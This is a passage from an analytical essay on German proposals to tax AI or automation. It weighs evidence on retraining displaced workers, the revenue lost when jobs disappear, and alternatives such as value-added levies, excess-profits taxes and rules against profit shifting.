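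The government could charge employers instead, as the 1976 law did. Employers replace the workers, and the court has already accepted that they have a responsibility for training. An insurer could still object that its money was training nurses for hospitals. A payroll levy would also make workers more expensive, which could give employers another reason to automate. And the levy would no longer be Wildberger's tax, because the companies with high AI revenue wouldn't be the ones paying it.

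### Whether retraining works

Even a fund reserved entirely for retraining would be of little use if the courses didn't help. The evidence that they do is moderately encouraging, though the benefits take time to appear.

*What Works?*, a 2018 paper by the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, is the standard review. It covers more than 200 studies of labor-market programs from around the world. Training raised the share of people in work by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a program ended. After that, the gain was almost 7 points, or about seven more people in work for every 100 who took a course.

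Seven in 100 may seem low partly because many of the others would have found work without a course. For the same reason, the number of people who needed training to get a job can't be determined from the number who finish it, which was about 74,000 among people on basic income support in 2025, according to the Bundestag's figures. Researchers try to estimate the effect by comparing each participant with an unemployed person of similar age, education and work history who didn't take the course. The comparison is imperfect because people who sign up for a two-year course may be more determined.

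The effect comes late because people in a course look for work less and rarely leave early to take a job, which economists call the lock-in effect. It was especially strong in the West German programs of the 1990s that Michael Lechner, Ruth Miquel and Conny Wunsch followed for more than seven years. All the programs reduced employment at first. The longest, which took about two years and most resembled the retraining Wildberger wants, eventually raised employment by more than 10 percentage points, and the gain seemed to last.

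A later German evaluation, by Annabelle Doerr and four co-authors, was less favorable. It studied the vouchers that the employment agency now gives unemployed people so they can choose their own course. Four to seven years after receiving a voucher, people were slightly more likely to have a job than they would have been without it, but they earned no more. Low-skilled people gained more, as did low- and medium-skilled people who took courses leading to a qualification. This is a reason to spend the money on full retraining for fewer people, even though short courses would reach more.

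Women and the long-term unemployed also gained more than average in the review by Card and his co-authors. The clerk displaced by AI in this example is a woman, but she may not fit any of the other groups that gain most. She already has a qualification and a work record, so she has better chances without a course and loses more income while she takes one. The occupation she chooses probably matters too. Thomas Kruppe and Julia Lang of the Institute for Employment Research, the agency's research institute, found good results for retraining in health care jobs, which supports one of Wildberger's two examples.

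Direct evidence on AI is just beginning to appear. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Benjamin Hyman and three co-authors examined 1.6 million periods of publicly funded job training in the United States between 2012 and 2023. They compared trainees with similar people who had only received help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI earned more after training, but their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of less exposed workers. Among exposed workers, those who aimed for jobs that involve a lot of AI had returns 29 percent lower than those who chose more general training.

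This is fairly good news for Wildberger, since he wants to move people into the trades and care, not turn them into AI specialists. It doesn't prove that his plan would work, though. Exposure to AI isn't the same as losing a job to it, and most of these people took their courses before ChatGPT existed. The gains also came mainly from the most recent years, when American employers were desperate for staff, whereas Card and his co-authors found that programs were more likely to help in a recession. Neither study covers anything like AI causing high unemployment across many occupations at once, so it is unclear which pattern would hold in that case.

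On 20 November, the CDU and its Bavarian sister party demanded a review of the sharply increased spending on the agency's existing courses (*Union will Ausgaben für Weiterbildung von Arbeitslosen überprüfen*, 2026). Five days later Yannick Bury, a CDU budget expert, asked labor minister Alexander Schweitzer of the SPD to check whether the courses made sense and succeeded (*CDU-Haushälter fordert Prüfung aller BA-Weiterbildungen*, 2026). Some critics call the courses a trick to improve the unemployment figures. Participants don't count as unemployed, but Faktenfackel's *Jouwatch* (2026), a fact check, rejects the claim that this is the courses' only purpose. To spend more on retraining, Wildberger would have to persuade his own party, which currently suspects that the courses cost too much.

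The delay also matters for his "growth first" timetable. If the tax took effect only after AI had displaced many clerks, they would still need more than two years to finish their courses, and the gain in employment might take a year or two longer to appear. The state would do better to borrow for the courses at the start and use the tax to repay the debt.

### What the state loses when a job disappears

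Retraining is only one of the costs. In a September paper quoted by Cornelißen, the SPD's parliamentary group warns that the state may lose wage tax when machines take over more tasks. The following illustration compares that possible loss with the proceeds of the AI tax, assuming that AI replaces 100,000 clerks who each earn €50,000 and that none of them finds another job within the year.

| | Per clerk and year | For 100,000 clerks |
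|---|---|---|
| Social contributions, employer and worker | €21,150 | €2.1 billion |
| Income tax for a single person, about | €6,800 | €0.7 billion |
| Total loss | about €28,000 | €2.8 billion |
| Proceeds of a 3% tax on AI software | | €0.48 billion |

The tax would make up for about 17,000 lost jobs. To make up for all 100,000, it would need a rate of 17.5 percent, assuming it didn't reduce AI purchases. These figures leave out unemployment benefit, which would cost about another €2 billion. At the rates other countries charge on digital services, the experts in Kipper's article are right that an AI tax wouldn't save the welfare state.

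The calculation deliberately leaves out two things that would reduce the state's loss. Many of the clerks would find new work, some of them quickly, and the companies that replaced them would earn more. An employer who replaces a clerk costing about €60,500 with a €15,000 AI service saves about €45,500. If the employer keeps that as profit in Germany, it pays about €13,700 more in profit tax, almost half of what the state lost. With a €55,000 service, the extra profit tax would be only about €1,700.

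But most of the loss falls on the pension, health, care and unemployment insurance funds, while profit tax goes to the federal government, the states and the towns. Cornelißen points out that a company with several sites divides its local business tax among them according to the wages it pays at each one. A town whose office loses 300 clerks can therefore receive less tax from a company that has become more profitable.

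On the same figures, retraining looks like a reasonable but slow investment. Suppose the state pays €25,000 in course fees for each of 100 clerks, or €2.5 million in total, and ten more of them find jobs at their old salary than would have without the courses, which is roughly the effect of the long West German programs. Those ten would pay €280,000 a year in taxes and contributions, so the state would recover the fees in about nine years. Savings on unemployment benefit would shorten that time, but some of the 100 would otherwise have been working during the two years of training, which would lengthen it.

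## Whether one tax can serve both aims

Gates wants a robot tax both to encourage employers to keep workers and to pay for retraining. These aims conflict, because an employer who keeps a clerk instead of using AI pays no robot tax, so the tax can fund retraining only if employers go on using AI. Wildberger asked only for revenue, so the conflict is mainly a problem for Gates. Taxes on the jobs that a robot tax saves would make up for some of the lost revenue.

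### The rate and the shrinking base

A tax brings in its rate multiplied by its base, and the base usually shrinks as the rate rises:

Receipts = rate × base at that rate

The charge on replaced labor is €10,500 a year for each clerk whom an employer replaces. If employers would replace 100,000 clerks without the charge, it might prevent 5 percent of those replacements when AI is very cheap and 60 percent when AI costs almost as much as the clerks.

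| | Cheap AI | Expensive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks replaced despite the charge | 95,000 | 40,000 |
| Receipts from the charge | €998 million | €420 million |
| Jobs kept | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Taxes and contributions on the jobs kept | €140 million | €1.68 billion |

Suppose the government doubles the charge to €21,000 and the effect on employers also doubles. If AI is cheap, receipts rise to €1.89 billion. If AI is expensive, every employer keeps its clerks and the charge raises nothing. Receipts with expensive AI peak at €438 million, when the charge is €8,750 and employers replace half of the clerks. Raising the charge above that level saves more jobs but reduces receipts.

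The state's total revenue may be highest when the charge itself raises little. As the last row of the table shows, a clerk who keeps her job brings in about €28,000 a year, while an employer who replaces her pays €10,500. The row overstates the gain from keeping her, because some replaced clerks would have found other jobs and paid tax there. But if more than about 40 percent of them would still be out of work, the state is better off when the employer keeps the clerk. This advantage shrinks over the years as more people find new jobs.

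The shrinking base matters even less for retraining. The charge raises €10,500 a year per displaced clerk in both columns, because the number of payments falls with the number of people who need a course. That covers €25,000 in course fees in less than two and a half years. The shrinking base would be a worry only if the government had promised the money to spending that doesn't shrink, such as pensions.

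An AI revenue tax, by contrast, would be a steady source of money but a very weak deterrent, because it would barely reduce sales of AI software. If German customers bought 1 percent less AI software for each 1 percent increase in its price, a 3 percent tax would raise €466 million, compared with €480 million if sales did not fall.

### Two goals, two instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets. Suppose the government in the expensive case wants to keep 50,000 jobs and raise €1 billion. A charge of €8,750 would keep the jobs but leave the budget €562 million short, and no other charge would raise more. An AI revenue tax of about 3.5 percent on the software market could raise the rest. The two taxes complement each other in this example, since Gates's tax is poor at raising revenue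 and Wildberger's is poor at keeping jobs.

If AI is cheap, adding a second instrument wouldn't make the first one work. The charge would have to reach €105,000 a year to keep 50,000 clerks in their jobs, far more than a clerk costs.

Tinbergen's rule applies to governments with exact targets, and Gates has none. He wants to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and raise some money for those who lose their jobs. In the expensive case, every increase in the charge up to €8,750 slows replacement further and raises more money, though a tax in that range may still be too low to do enough for either aim.

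Governments often rely on taxes that raise money while discouraging what they tax. Germany's tobacco tax brings in about €15 billion a year and also leads some people to smoke less. Critics mocked the Schröder government's energy taxes as *Rasen für die Rente*, speeding for the pension, because the pension insurance lost revenue with every liter of petrol that drivers saved. The taxes still raised money, since people had to drive and heat their homes.

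However, once a retraining program depends on the receipts, the minister who runs it has a reason to hope that employers keep replacing people, and a finance minister has a reason not to raise the rate above the level that brings in the most revenue.

Falling prices also help Gates's case. As AI gets cheaper, the same charge would shift from mostly delaying replacement (the right-hand column of the table) to mostly raising money (the left-hand column). That roughly fits his idea of gaining time first and funding assistance afterwards. But AI prices are falling so fast that the first period might be short.

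### Alternatives in the German debate

Most German participants who want more money from automation don't propose either man's tax.

| Proposal | Base | Aim it serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added levy | Wages and profits | Money, and a smaller tax advantage for machines | Doesn't reach the profits of foreign AI providers |
| KIberblick's automation levy | Wages and profits, at a higher rate for firms with high profits and few staff | Money, with some deterrence | High profits don't prove that a firm has replaced anyone |
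| Excess-profits tax | Profits above a threshold | Money | The profits may not arise in Germany |
| Lower contributions on wages | None | Less reason to replace people | Costs the state money |
| Rules against profit shifting | Profits that companies now report elsewhere | Money | Other countries have to agree |

### The value-added levy

A value-added levy would replace contributions charged on wages alone with a charge on a firm's wages and profits together. Suppose an engineering firm pays €10 million in wages and makes €2 million in profit, while a software firm pays €2 million in wages and makes €10 million in profit. Under today's rules, the engineering firm owes about €2.1 million in employer contributions and the software firm €0.4 million. A levy of 10.6 percent on wages and profits would raise the same total, but each firm would pay €1.27 million.

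West Germans argued about this in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when microelectronics reached factories and offices and unemployment passed two million. Herbert Ehrenberg, the SPD labor minister until 1982, suggested basing employers' pension contributions on value added, and Austria's social affairs minister, Alfred Dallinger, campaigned for something similar. People called it the *Maschinensteuer*, or machine tax, although it would not have taxed machines directly. The name fit best when the proposal also counted depreciation, because companies with expensive equipment would then have paid more. Opponents objected that this would punish investment. No West German government introduced the levy, and it probably became much less urgent when employment began to grow again in the mid-1980s.

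Italy introduced such a tax in 1998. Its regional tax on business activity, IRAP, applies roughly to a firm's wages, profits and interest, and replaced several other charges, including health contributions. Because the base included wages, firms owed the tax even when they made a loss, and they complained that it taxed jobs. In 2015 Italy let them deduct the wages of permanent employees, which removed most wages from the base. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that IRAP did not count as a second VAT, so a German version would have a good chance of being accepted too.

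The levy would reduce the tax advantage of machines without removing it. The employer now saves money by replacing the clerk on €50,000 with any AI service that costs less than about €60,500. The 10.6 percent levy would lower that limit to about €55,900. It wouldn't fall to €50,000, because the employer subtracts purchased services, but not wages, when it calculates value added. A German AI provider would close the gap by paying the levy on its own wages and profits, but a provider in California would pay nothing to the German funds. This mattered much less in the 1980s, when a company's machines stood in its own factory.

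The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, has noticed the same problem. Its paper *Künstliche Intelligenz digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit* asks how far it makes sense to keep tying the welfare state to wage labor if value added grows much faster than wages. The association thinks a lot depends on whether AI creates new value in Germany or mainly replaces existing work while the returns go to foreign providers. A value-added levy would work well in the first case and poorly in the second.

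### KIberblick's automation levy

Cornelißen rejects an AI revenue tax because it applies to the tool rather than to its effect on jobs. His own proposal starts from value added and sets the rate by the ratio of a firm's profit to its staff costs. The software firm in the example, which makes €5 of profit for every euro of wages, would pay a higher rate than the engineering firm, which makes 20 cents. He doesn't specify the rates.

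The rest of the design mostly aims to prevent tax avoidance. Profits are easier to move than salaries, so the tax office would average them over several years and assess whole corporate groups. It would also count each person's pay only up to a cap, since otherwise an owner could lower the rate by turning €5 million of profit into a salary. Firms could deduct what they spend on retraining people or moving them to other jobs. This deduction would reward the behavior Wildberger wants to pay for, but would not require a fund.

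A gradual allowance would exempt small firms. Cornelißen would measure size by revenue or value added, not headcount, because otherwise a law firm could escape the levy by automating and going from 60 people to 20. He also rejects a charge on firms that employ fewer people than they used to, because it would run out after a few years, when the smaller workforce became the new average. Like a charge on replaced labor, it would also spare start-ups. A levy on the current ratio of profit to staff costs avoids both problems.

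But the ratio is only loosely related to automation. A drug company with a valuable patent can make large profits with few employees, even if it has never automated a job. A supermarket chain can replace thousands of cashiers, pass the savings on to its customers and keep a low ratio. Cornelißen concedes part of this. When a small law firm replaces its clerks with software, he expects some of its value added to move to the software makers, model providers and data centers, which would then pay the tax. So large companies would help pay for job losses that others cause. He finds this defensible because he is trying to finance the welfare state, not to hold each employer responsible for its decisions.

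That argument is reasonable, but it again assumes that Germany can tax the software makers and data centers. The levy would also penalize commercial success more than the replacement of workers, so it is better suited to raising money than to protecting jobs.

### Excess profits and the SPD's paper

An excess-profits tax applies only to profits above some normal level. On 3 September 2026, Matthias Miersch, who leads the SPD's parliamentary group, said the group would discuss such a tax on AI companies whose profits passed a certain threshold. Unternehmen-Heute's *SPD-Fraktion diskutiert Übergewinnsteuer auf KI-Konzerne*, an AFP report, presents the tax as a topic for a two-day meeting, not as a decision the group had made.

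In theory, an excess-profits tax is a very good way to raise money. A company that earns an ordinary return pays nothing extra, so it has no reason to invest less. But like an ordinary profit tax, it wouldn't deter a company from automating a clerk's job.

The hard part is deciding which profits are excessive. When energy prices soared in 2022, the EU required oil, gas and coal companies to pay at least 33 percent of any profit more than 20 percent above their 2018 to 2021 average. Oil companies had years of profits to compare with, but an AI company that made no money until last year has an average of zero or less, so its whole profit would count as excess under that rule. Germany could use the return on invested capital instead, but the company could still report its profits elsewhere, leaving the Munich sales office with €250,000 of taxable profit and no excess to tax.

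The SPD group adopted its position paper the next day, titled *Damit Fortschritt bei allen ankommt: gute Arbeit im KI-Zeitalter* (roughly "So that progress reaches everyone: good work in the age of AI"). The draft that AFP saw listed AI-driven productivity gains, a possible "AI dividend" and capital income as further sources of funding for social insurance. In it, the group also called for fair taxation of large technology companies but insisted that it did not want to slow progress.

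The adopted text, as Cornelißen quotes it, calls for a broader base for the welfare state, with all working people and "further sources of income and value creation" gradually contributing more. It leaves the instrument, the rate and the tax base open. The part about all working people has little to do with AI, since most German civil servants and many self-employed people don't pay into the public pension insurance. In its website summary, *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (2026), the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion stresses co-determination, data protection and training, and doesn't mention a tax on AI.

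The SPD group has agreed on a direction that could lead to a value-added levy, a tax on capital income or several other measures. It hasn't adopted Miersch's excess-profits tax, and the quoted text doesn't commit it to a tax on AI revenue. The group shares Gates's concern about lost wage tax revenue, but it wants to finance the welfare state from more sources rather than make machines more expensive.

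### Cheaper workers

If social contributions make it too attractive to replace people, the most direct remedy is to cut the contributions. This is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues found best for the United States. Cutting contributions would not require employers to apply a definition of AI or officials to find out why a clerk left.

A 3 percent AI revenue tax would raise too little to cut contributions much. Each percentage point of German pension contributions brings in roughly €17 billion a year, so the tax's €480 million would pay for a cut of about 0.03 points, worth €14 a year on a salary of €50,000. Lowering the employer's share to the American level of 7.65 percent would take well over €200 billion a year.

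No AI tax under discussion would raise close to that sum, so the money would have to come from a broad tax. Germany did this on a small scale in 2007, when it raised the standard rate of VAT from 16 to 19 percent and used one of the three points to reduce unemployment contributions. This fits Tinbergen's advice, with one instrument to make workers cheaper to employ and another to replace the lost revenue. The obvious objection is that pensioners and unemployed people also pay VAT but gain nothing from lower contributions.

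A cut could be limited to the workers most at risk, such as people in their first job, which would cost much less. But the employment agency would have to decide who is at risk, and that would bring back some of the problems of a robot tax.

### Stopping profit shifting

In a debate with Max Hauser, Julia Jirmann argues that an AI tax misses the problem. Jirmann, who works on tax policy for Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, a German group that campaigns for fairer taxes, calls instead for effective international rules against profit shifting, an excess-profits tax and a tax on billionaires. The first two belong together because Germany can collect an excess-profits tax only on profits it is allowed to tax.

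The amount that better rules would raise depends on what other countries concede. Suppose again that an AI company makes a profit of €40 million on €100 million of German sales and reports almost none of that profit in Germany. If Germany could tax the whole profit at 30 percent, it would collect €12 million, four times as much as from a 3 percent AI revenue tax. But the United States would be unlikely to agree, since engineers in California did most of the work.

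The OECD's more modest plan for the largest groups would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above a 10 percent margin. If the company had a 40 percent profit margin worldwide, €30 million of its profit on German sales would be above that threshold. Germany could tax €7.5 million of it and would collect €2.25 million, compared with €3 million from the revenue tax. A rival with the same German sales but a 10 percent margin would owe nothing under the plan and €3 million under the revenue tax.

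So Jirmann's remedy is fairer to weak companies but may raise less money unless the rules go well beyond what governments have negotiated so far. Like the excess-profits tax and the billionaire tax, it would do nothing to protect clerks' jobs, though the billionaire tax would fall on some owners of the AI companies if they live in Germany.

### Which objections apply to which tax

Hauser, an editor at *Surplus*, thinks an AI tax makes sense if people understand it as a tax on automation, which is closer to Gates's aim than to what Wildberger said. Hauser is therefore defending a different tax from the one Jirmann criticizes for leaving the profits of large companies alone. One could accept both positions by closing the loopholes for profits and also taxing employers who automate. Neither position gives much support to a tax on what AI companies sell.

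The most common objection from business is that the tax would slow progress. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026), Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, responded three days after Wildberger's interview. She called the tax "absolutely the wrong way", because a tax on the use of AI would in effect tax progress and productivity. This objection applies to both taxes but is much more serious for a robot tax. A 3 percent AI revenue tax makes productivity gains slightly more expensive as a side effect, while a €10,500 robot tax is meant to prevent some of them. Gates accepts some slowdown, so Janik would have to persuade him that it would do more harm than he thinks. Wildberger wants companies to use more AI, so for him any slowdown is a disadvantage.

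The experts in Kipper's article add that an AI tax would stifle Germany's competitiveness. Bitkom's *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026) makes the same complaint about the planned EU digital tax, which Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, called the wrong approach. That tax would apply to revenue from advertising, marketplaces and user data, so the argument extends to AI only by analogy. The argument is also weak for AI, since a 3 percent AI revenue tax would barely raise most companies' costs. A charge on replaced labor would handicap exporters much more.

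The experts' warning about small and medium-sized companies applies more to a robot tax than to a revenue tax with a high threshold, because these companies would owe the robot tax themselves. If the government exempted them, the tax would not protect their employees.

Kipper's experts are more convincing when they say that an AI tax misses the cause of the welfare state's problems. Germany's population is aging, and neither tax would increase the number of young people paying contributions. This objection weakens the case for using the tax to rescue the pension system, but it matters less for Wildberger's proposal, since he asked for money to retrain workers. Gates's unit-of-labor tax is the most vulnerable to the objection, because FICA pays for pensions and health care, and a tax that succeeded in deterring companies from replacing workers would raise less for both.

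Wildberger's tax depends on a definition of AI revenue and Gates's on a definition of a replaced job, and both definitions are disputed. Cornelißen's levy, excess-profits taxes and lower contributions need neither definition, which is the best argument they share. The threat of American tariffs applies far more to the revenue tax, since the US government would have little reason to object to a charge that German employers pay when they replace German workers.

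Some criticism is aimed at any new tax. The liberal FDP rejected the SPD's ideas before the SPD group had adopted its paper, and accused it of misjudging the country's "dramatic situation" (*FDP lehnt SPD-Vorschlag für KI-Steuer ab* (2026)). The Left Party's parliamentary group, by contrast, sees an urgent need to act and calls the government's hesitation a sign of an "absolute lack of vision" in its press release *KI-Steuer* (Fraktion Die Linke im Bundestag). The case for acting soon is easier to defend than any particular tax, since a retraining program takes years to show results.

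Wildberger's own reason for waiting is growth. In September he told the weekly *Die Zeit* that with AI Germany could reach growth rates like China's, which he put at more than 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, a German economy of about €4.5 trillion would grow by €225 billion in one year. The state usually takes around 40 percent of national income in taxes and contributions, so it could collect about €90 billion more, almost 190 times the receipts of a 3 percent AI revenue tax. But it would collect that much only if the growth were divided among German wages, profits and spending in the usual proportions. If companies earned more with fewer employees and sent a growing share of their revenue to AI providers abroad, the state would get a smaller part of each additional euro.
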